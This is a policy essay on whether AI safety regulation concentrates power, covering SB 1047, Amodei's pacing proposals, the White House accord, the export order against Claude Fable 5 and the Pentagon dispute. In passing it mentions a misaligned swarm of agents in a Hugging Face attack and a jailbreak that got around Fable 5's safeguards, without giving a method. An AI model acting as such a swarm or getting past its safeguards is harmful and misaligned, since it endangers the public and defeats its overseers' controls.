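Many people go further and say the companies talk about catastrophe to win such rules. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers this clearly false. He points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. A 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

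Alexander also lists people who gave up money to raise the alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. Alexander counts Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, as independent of the major AI companies, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, which makes him a slightly weaker example. LeCun, the one of the three who isn't worried, now runs a $3 billion AI company, so commercial interest could just as easily explain reassurance as alarm.

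Alexander's other main evidence is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that AI developers might enter an arms race and neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise money and win.

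This is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger, or the idea of cooperating, to protect Anthropic's lead. It is weaker evidence about the whole industry, since by Hedley's account another industry leader cared mostly about winning. The survey supports the claim that AI is dangerous but doesn't show that researchers favor any particular rule.

### Who backed SB 1047

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, though they should have welcomed it if they saw safety rules as a way to shut out competitors. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then cautiously supported the bill. Elon Musk supported it too, although his company xAI was only a year old and, by the usual reasoning about fixed costs, newcomers had the most to fear from the bill.

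The record is strong evidence against the claim that the big companies were behind the bill. It doesn't show that the bill would have been harmless to competition, because companies can misjudge their interests or dislike a rule for other reasons, such as the risk of lawsuits. They can also oppose one rule while seeking another that suits them better. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation in June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

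Critics could also question the interests of advocates outside the companies. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 1047. He gave up his stake in an AI company after opponents of the bill called the stake a conflict of interest.

### Sincere proposals and their effects

Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes but objects to his proposals. He complains that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. As with SB 53, the extra cost would fall mainly on companies that weren't doing this work before.

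A sincere company would also adopt a practice first and then ask the government to require it of everyone, so the pattern Karpf describes is weak evidence about motives. It does show that the rule raises rivals' costs more than Anthropic's. That matters little if the rule covers only OpenAI, Google and a few others of similar size, which can easily afford it. But if the rule covers a startup, it may protect Anthropic from competition, whatever Amodei intended.

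A rule can also constrain a company and entrench it at the same time. American regulators watched the biggest banks much more closely after the 2008 financial crisis, and those banks kept their dominant position. Regulation could therefore check executives by limiting what their companies may do, as advocates argue, and still leave few companies in the market.

### Amodei's three steps

The pacing proposals of autumn 2026 are the hardest case for advocates, because they ask competing companies to slow down together. Amodei began the debate on September 12 with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He thought that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the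 danger, though he didn't want to halt training.

His plan had three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives an outside team roughly the access of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
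2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

On November 30, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Besides embedded evaluators, he asked for mandatory testing and for risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block internal training as well as releases, subject to a defined administrative process. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models, and another rule would moderate the industry's overall pace. Parekh describes this last rule as a set of capability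 thresholds that a company could pass only with matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's own is only 14. A company might refuse to wait the full period alone whether it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down or mainly wanted to slow its rivals. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests investors didn't expect the restraint to hurt the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

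### Why slowing down together resembles a cartel

Suppose five companies each spend $10 billion a year on a new model, then agree that each will produce one only every two years, at the same cost per model. Each saves an average of $5 billion a year and keeps selling its old model without fear that a rival will make it obsolete, which is what a cartel would want. The agreement also gives every safety team twice as long to work on each model. An outsider can't tell from the agreement alone whether its members care about profit or safety.

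Slowing every AI company equally protects the leader, but capping how capable models can be helps its competitors catch up. Suppose the leader's models improve by 10 points a year on some scale, and a rival is 5 points behind, which is six months of progress. If a rule halves everyone's rate of progress, the gap is still 5 points, but the rival now needs 12 months to cover it. If the rule instead holds the leader at its present level for a year, the rival catches up after six months.

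By this test, Amodei's waiting period looks fairly good for competition. It would apply to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so it would mostly delay the leaders. The rule on the industry's overall pace could help or hurt competition, depending on whether legislators limited how capable models could become or how fast they could improve.

Under American antitrust law, such agreements are suspect even when their purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Amodei accepted in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust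 Concerns Mount*. OpenAI then disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Yildirim writes that the companies' antitrust worries made many people suspect ulterior motives.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks. Amodei's hopes for cooperation in 2017 are some evidence against the accusation, at least in his case. But an exemption could do damage even if the request is sincere, because once competitors may lawfully discuss when to release their products, outsiders will struggle to tell whether they are discussing safety or profits.

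A law that set the limit would avoid most of this problem, since companies that obey a statute don't have to agree with one another on anything. Amodei's November principles therefore depend much less on antitrust relief than his second step did in September. Companies could also share test methods and incident reports without agreeing on how fast to develop their models.

### OpenAI's shared limits

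OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed, came out on the same day as Amodei's principles. It says AI companies should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities. The companies would loosen the limits as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, and would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's reasoning that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

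Pachocki's proposed limit is closer to a cap on how capable models can become than to a limit on how fast they improve, so it would probably let followers catch up. The harder problem is who sets it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, says that Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which is pretraining loss in another form. If the leading companies choose both the measure and the limit, they can choose ones that suit the way they already train their models.

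Altman and Brockman also write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". That is hard to reconcile with asking competitors to agree on limits, unless someone outside the group can overrule them. OpenAI's earlier proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, goes some way toward such an outside check. It calls for national and international standards with common ways to measure AI systems and report incidents.

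### Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without government backing of that kind, he expects embedded evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

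He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator paid a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, while one paid the same amount by people invested in Anthropic would hardly be independent. Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that the company can revoke any authority METR has.

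Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is too harsh. Even the September essay asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other companies. The point about pay still holds, because a legal mandate doesn't stop evaluators from hoping for a better job at the company they evaluate. A compulsory levy on the companies would help, with a public agency using it to employ the evaluators. If the agency employed 50 evaluators at $400,000 each and charged five companies equally, each company would owe $4 million a year, roughly half an hour of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. The agency could also bar evaluators from joining those companies for a few years.

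Karpf would prefer that existing authorities do more. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who thinks the agency could be far more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. This would require no new standards written by companies, though the FTC would have to be willing to act.

### The White House accord

What the companies got in September was much weaker than the law Amodei wanted. On September 29 Trump signed a two-page accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Musk for xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for frontier models:

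- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". His list of agencies that could deal with misuse included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices.

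The accord does little to check executives. Its most useful part is the outside auditor, but each company chooses its own auditor and the findings go to the company's board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and this is the part most likely to increase their collective power. Trump said he would consult the industry before appointing someone to oversee the accord, which is consistent with Stigler's argument that industries tend to gain control of their own regulation. The White House had already met the largest companies in August to discuss how to handle frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

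So the leading companies and the government drew closer together without any binding safety law. Baker had feared that such a law would have much the same effect. Several signatories presented the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The text also allows for later legislation.

### The campaign against Anthropic

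Some safety advocates now treat Anthropic as an opponent. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By November 24 they had counted over 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI.

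It would be strange for a movement acting as Anthropic's front to publish this, particularly since the center had co-sponsored the California bill that Anthropic came to support. But not all the signatories shared the center's reasons. Some were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so the number of signatures doesn't measure support for stricter rules.

The statement also shows that people can distrust Anthropic without accepting Baker's conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

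### What the public wants

If regulation is supposed to be the public's check on AI companies, it matters whether the public wants it. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In a Pew survey published the same year, 58% worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Roughly six in ten had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and about as many had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it well. The distrust of companies fits the advocates' case for regulation, while the distrust of government fits their critics' concern about giving it more power.

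During the fight over SB 1047, opponents published a poll with a heavily slanted question. Supporters and opponents then worked out neutral wording together, and Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25%, but the governor vetoed it. Stigler's theory would predict this outcome when a few companies care far more about a bill than the many people who support it do.

That may be changing. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters in the November midterm elections showed they were "unhappy about AI". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds majority in each house.

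## Civilian rules now or security-state control later

Even if Trump vetoes whatever Congress passes, the government can still intervene in AI under older laws on exports and military purchasing, and in 2026 it used both against Anthropic. Some advocates therefore argue that critics are wrong to compare safety rules with no government control, because no government will leave a decisive technology alone for long. In their view, a country can either adopt civilian rules early, with public debate and court review, or wait for a crisis and have military and intelligence bodies control AI secretly, with little public review.

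Advocates who give this reply concede that the state will gain power over AI and dispute only which officials will hold it and under what law. The reply also depends on two premises: that the state will step in anyway, and that early civilian rules would make its intervention rarer or milder. There is much better evidence for the first premise than for the second.

### Forecasts of state control

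In the best-known forecast, the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some kind of superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd to expect the government to let a startup develop superintelligence. In his view, the state might not have to seize any companies, since it could work with them much as the Pentagon works with its large contractors.

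Advocates of civilian rules can use this forecast only if they reject the conclusion Aschenbrenner drew from it. He thought licensing proposals were based on a misunderstanding of the problem, and he trusted the government's chain of command more than he trusted the head of a startup.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that full public ownership of AI companies was unlikely. They expected the government to gain control gradually through many separate measures, such as security requirements and limits on who may use a model. The companies would stay in private hands but make fewer of their own decisions.

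More generally, we can expect intervention because states insist on a monopoly on force. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* treats conflict between the nation-state and the corporation as inevitable for this reason. If that is right, the pressure for control comes from the power of the technology and will outlast any one president.

### The order against Fable 5

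On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release. The order stated that nothing in its section on testing authorized mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

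The two sides disagreed about the danger. Officials had learned, apparently from Anthropic investor Amazon, of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives Sacks's account that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a request to read some code and repair its flaws. The company says this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

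The legal basis was new too. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs an export license. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never about access to a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reason to doubt that sending a prompt and getting an answer counts as exporting anything, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence in a few named countries, although the order covered foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory more plausible, but notes that in January the House of Representatives had thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export law to remote access.

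Dean Ball contrasted the episode with drug regulation in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The table develops that contrast.

| | Civilian approval on the FDA model | The Fable order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute that lists the grounds for refusal | Export law, in a use without precedent |
| Publicity | Detailed written reasons | A private letter, which Bloomberg published four days later |
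| Court review | Appeals inside the agency, then in court | No appeal built in, though a company called Legion Legaltech sued after 11 days |
| Scope | One drug for a stated use | Two models from one company, and all foreign nationals |
| Reversal | The company answers the stated objections | Negotiation, with no published conditions |

A civilian agency can still be secretive. In 1946 Congress passed a law that moved control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission and made most information about nuclear weapons secret by default. A civilian agency will have the features in the table only if legislators write them into the law.

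The Fable order was at least easy to reverse. In late June the government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and it lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to work with companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The government gained early access to the models without a new law, and some of the largest companies in the industry got to draft the scale.

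The effects abroad lasted longer. Kahn reported that Britain began to study how losing access to American models would affect it. A Japanese developer advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". According to Lawfare, the lost trust will likely be hard to repair.

### Whether a civilian law would have prevented it

Several commentators drew the advocates' conclusion from the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight but called the order "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the launch. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argued that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to issue private, one-off directives. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* predicted that such interventions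 would become more frequent as AI grew more powerful.

California's SB 53, a civilian law already in force, made no difference because a state transparency law gives nobody a say over a federal export order.

A federal law requiring testing probably would have helped. Evaluators would have checked Fable's safeguards against a published standard before launch, and officials who later heard about a jailbreak could have asked whether it breached that standard. Anthropic says that its own teams, outside groups and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Under such a law, a narrow jailbreak might well have led to a repair instead of a shutdown.

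But a new law wouldn't cancel the old powers. If the executive order's language about licensing didn't stop Commerce, a testing statute might not either, unless it said that officials could block a model only through the new procedure. Courts could enforce that clause far more easily than an assurance in an executive order, which the president can change.

It's also unclear how much we can infer about governments in general from the order. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, and Ball points out that Anthropic was a political opponent of the administration. If the order was mainly punishment, it is weak evidence that every state will take control of powerful AI. But OpenAI wasn't in a feud with the government, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked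 OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

So far the pattern looks more like soft nationalization than Aschenbrenner's government project. The companies remain private, but officials have started to influence who may use their best models and when.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. The department wanted Claude available for "all lawful use", as the Hoover Institution describes it, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

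Some people accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for wanting regulation and then resisting the government. 80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026) replies that how the government gets involved, and on what terms, matters as well as whether it does. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, objected that officials had created the designation to defend against foreign spies. He feared it would let the government destroy any domestic company without legal review.

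Courts did review it, with different results. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

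The majority's reasoning could apply to every developer, not just Anthropic, because all developers can influence the models they train. A supplier that wants to keep its military contracts now has a strong reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers.

A civilian licensing or testing law would almost certainly not have changed this outcome. Such laws deal with whether a model is safe to release, but the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about what a customer could do with it. Limits on the state's use of AI would have been more relevant. "All lawful use" covers anything Congress hasn't prohibited, and Amodei notes that agencies can legally buy data about Americans from private companies and analyze it in bulk. If Congress banned this, Anthropic would have less need to ban it by contract.

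The falling cost of surveillance makes the gap more urgent. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, predicted that by 2030 monitoring every corner of the country would cost less than remodeling the White House. That date may be too early, but surveillance used to require many people, some of whom could refuse.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December *The New York Times* reported that, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in encryption, the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked them to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping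 anyone develop new attacks.

A civilian regime would probably have made little difference to the request itself. Protecting codes is part of the NSA's job, and any sensible law would allow temporary secrecy about an attack.

A law could have left a better record, however, by requiring any agency that asks a company to stop research to notify a congressional committee, and to publish the request once the danger has passed. Because a request isn't an order, a company can refuse it. But if the company quietly agrees, a court has nothing to review and the public may never hear of the request.

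### Tools that a security agency could inherit

Critics can accept that security-state control is worse and still oppose civilian rules, because the rules might make that control easier to impose. A civilian regulator compiles lists of data centers, sets up channels for confidential reports and gets companies used to asking permission. In an emergency, the government can put a security agency in charge of this system.

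Some advocates' own plans support this fear. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out how modest duties could grow:

| Early duty | What it could become |
|---|---|
| Telling the government about a large training run | A risk assessment, then official approval before training |
| Describing security measures | Stricter standards, with help from intelligence agencies |
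| Reporting large data centers | Regular usage reports, then inspections |
| Sharing safety test results | Independent tests, then permission to release |

Governments could also stop noncompliant companies from accumulating advanced chips. The plan ends with a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies, which would eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield thinks this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology firms. He expects the first institutions to create "their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". A critic would see those pressures as a reason not to create the institutions.

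The growth isn't inevitable. Belfield's paper partly built on the 2023 American executive order on AI, which Trump revoked four months after the paper came out. Legislators also narrowed SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The Fable order shows that a security agency can act without any of these tools, so refusing to pass civilian rules doesn't take that power away. The agency needed only to send one letter under a 2018 law, and the company obeyed.

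Better tools could still make such an order last longer. Commerce's restriction also hit American customers, because Anthropic couldn't tell who was foreign, and the disruption at home was a reason to end it quickly. If a safety law had required Anthropic to check every user's identity, the government could have shut out only foreigners and kept the restriction in place with much less political backlash. Safety measures also create records that officials might one day want for other purposes. With Fable, for example, Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

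Advocates who argue that civilian rules now would prevent security-state control later need some reason to think the rules would reduce the chance of that control enough to outweigh their own harms, without making the control much worse if it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that security-state control would do 10 units of harm and has a 60% chance of happening without civilian rules. The expected harm is then 6. Suppose also that the rules themselves do 1 unit of harm. If they cut the chance to 40%, the total expected harm falls to 5 and the rules are worth having. If they cut it only to 55%, the total rises to 6.5. If they cut it to 40% but give security agencies tools that raise the harm of control to 16, the total rises to 7.4.

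### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball agrees with advocates that frontier AI needs governing, but he argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a single government regulator is the wrong body to do it.

Ball worries that AI companies would capture a central regulator, since a regulator that knows less than the companies tends to defer to them. But Ball worries at least as much about lobbying by other industries and professions. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies, which are among the most powerful lobbies in the country. A central regulator would give all of them one place to push for rules that protect their jobs, such as requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, and that a supposedly technical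 agency would let them avoid doing so.

He also doubts that a government agency could do the work, because agencies adopt new technology slowly and Congress underfunds even those that both parties support. His example is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had too little money and outdated computer systems. A year later, Commerce used the export rules this bureau administers to shut down Fable.

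Ball's alternative is a set of competing private regulators that the government authorizes and oversees. A developer could choose to join one and meet its standards, and in return courts couldn't hold the developer liable when customers misused its models. Competition would keep any one regulator from having a monopoly, but it could also push regulators to lower their standards to attract developers, so Ball adds safeguards against this. But the protection from liability would remove one of the few existing checks on AI companies that don't depend on officials.

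In December 2025 Ball still opposed acting early. He said in an interview that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", according to the summary in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (80000_Hours, 2025). The Fable order was that kind of reaction, but he found it perplexing. He wrote that American policy had swung within weeks from implausibly permissive to incomprehensibly strict.

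In June he proposed that Congress pass a law putting "real guardrails on both industry and government". He still didn't want an FDA for AI. He wanted technical experts to judge questions such as how serious a jailbreak is, because political leaders lacked time and had prejudices about the company. Elected politicians would decide what is fair and how much risk to accept. His position is close to the advocates' argument for civilian rules, although he distrusts the central agency that many of them prefer.

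### Limits on officials and companies

Advocates of a civilian regulator propose safeguards against abuse of its power. Anthropic asked in its June statement for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its framework tries to provide one by listing four risks and allowing fast court appeals. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

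A court challenge may take too long to help a developer. The Fable controls ended a week after the first known lawsuit against them, but an appeals ruling on the Pentagon's designation took about seven months, and a leading model may well lose its lead in that time. Having restrictions lapse on a set date unless a judge extends them would protect developers better than an ordinary right to sue.

Narrow scope may also be temporary. Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than airplanes, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. A civilian regime would face the most pressure to become a military one at that point. Legislators could prepare by requiring a new vote before the agency's powers expand.

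In the same essay Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". For companies, he recommends regulation and more separation of powers than businesses usually have. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. For governments, besides closing the loophole on purchased data, he suggests three limits:

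- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, possibly with a judicial off switch.
- The government should not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country.
- Anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

Some of these limits would also serve Anthropic, which has fought the Pentagon over weapons and surveillance and sells the AI that citizens would use. They are still the part of his program that best answers people who fear the state, because they restrict officials' own use of AI, while even a carefully written testing law restricts only what officials may do to developers.

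## From licensing to transparency to mandatory testing: what advocates conceded

Limits on officials were much rarer in the proposals advocates made in 2023. Over the next two years, their proposals weakened from licensing to publication requirements, before Amodei and others asked for binding tests in 2026. The charge that the proposals concentrate power changed some details of the rules, but other causes explain most of the changes in their strength.

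### The white paper of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed safety standards for frontier models, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they didn't all endorse every claim.

The paper by Anderljung and colleagues was more cautious about licensing than its reputation among critics suggests. Licensing was one option for making developers comply. A developer would need a license to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps also to train one, since the model could be stolen before release and the company might already be using it internally. But Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, when there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other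 approaches looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive.

Near the end, it lists three dangers that closely match the concentration charge:

- *Centralization.* Licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies. The suggested remedies were powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and government support for wide access to low-risk systems.
- *Abuse by governments.* Narrow political interests or authoritarian regimes could misuse the power to restrict AI. Here the paper offers only questions, such as where to place the authority and what minimum powers it would need.
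- *Regulatory capture.* Regulators need the companies' expertise and may end up favoring them. The remedies were institutions that limit private influence, and early advice from academics and civil society.

### Acknowledging a risk and acting on it

Cullen O'Keefe, one of the paper's lead authors, later defended it in the comments on a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Another reader had complained that safety advocates needlessly polarized the debate by failing to appreciate open-source developers' fears about power. O'Keefe replied that the paper had acknowledged each of Howard's major points. O'Keefe thought that licensing itself outraged Howard, and that no polite wording would have changed that. But he agreed that the paper should have discussed centralization more.

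O'Keefe also recalled asking Howard whether he would still want to publish an AI system if it turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than the right to vote. Howard answered that AI isn't like an atomic bomb. O'Keefe thought this avoided the question of what policy should be if Howard was wrong.

O'Keefe is right that the paper acknowledged the risks, and it thanks Howard for his feedback. But its main remedies for centralization are competition policy and wider access, which are both outside the licensing system, so the license could have looked the same if nobody had worried about concentrated power. The closest thing to a change in the license itself is a suggestion that the government help smaller developers with compliance costs.

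A more demanding test is whether advocates gave up something they wanted to limit someone's power. O'Keefe argued that researchers should first make the full case for a policy and then revise it in response to critics, because people who open with a compromise tend to lose ground to those who don't. That is a reasonable way to debate, but it means we have to judge advocates by their later revisions.

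### Guardrails for computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues, including O'Keefe, Ngo and Bengio, took the problem more seriously in the next major paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They warned about centralization of power in the paper's abstract and discussed it at length, citing Howard. They accepted that centralizing power can have catastrophic results and that governments could use control over computing power to entrench authoritarian rule.

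Some of the options they examined would concentrate power more than a license does. Regulators could require chips that stop working unless someone renews their authorization, or allow a large training run to start only after several parties approve it. The authors disagreed about which options were desirable, and considered these two suitable only for extreme risks. They also noted that shared approval stops a lone developer from acting recklessly but gives everyone with a veto enormous power over technical progress.

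Sastry and colleagues recommended five guardrails:

1. Leave small-scale AI computing and non-AI chips alone. They estimated that AI data-center chips made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.
2. Protect privacy, for example by checking the identity only of customers who directly buy very large amounts of cloud computing.
3. Use advance controls only for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards.
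4. Review the thresholds and the list of controlled technologies at least once a year.
5. Write limits into the law. These could cover which controls officials may use, what information they may demand and whom they may regulate, with judicial review, public comment and independent inspectors inside the agency.

The first guardrail is a smaller concession than it seems. It exempts small specialized models that could be dangerous, but Sastry and colleagues admit that controls on computing power can't reliably restrict those models anyway. The fifth is a real concession, because court challenges and legal limits would sometimes stop a regulator from acting against a danger. The guardrails were only recommendations, though, and legislators were free to ignore them.

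### How SB 1047 changed before its passage

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill never required developers to wait for official approval, so it was not a licensing bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an early version, describes a new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department that would review annual certifications from developers. By the time the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote its analysis, also titled *SB 1047*, the division had moved to another agency, and the committee proposed putting it under a Board of Frontier Models.

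Wiener then narrowed the bill substantially. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains the changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety's political arm:

- The division disappeared. An existing agency took over its main tasks, which were updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The board stayed, with nine members instead of five.
- Developers would face civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A penalty for perjury was gone.
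- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes, a familiar standard in injury law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance".
- People who fine-tuned a model below a fixed spending limit had no duties, and no agency could change that limit.
- Developers had to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the division.

The fixed spending threshold for fine-tuning was a real concession. Someone could make a model more dangerous for less than that amount and have no duties under the bill, and regulators couldn't lower the threshold in response. Advocates accepted this gap to protect open-source developers.

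Another amendment, by contrast, removed one of the bill's few provisions aimed directly at market power. The provision required developers and cloud providers to use uniform price schedules, which would have made it harder for a dominant company to favor some customers over others. Wiener dropped it after startups and larger companies complained about unintended consequences.

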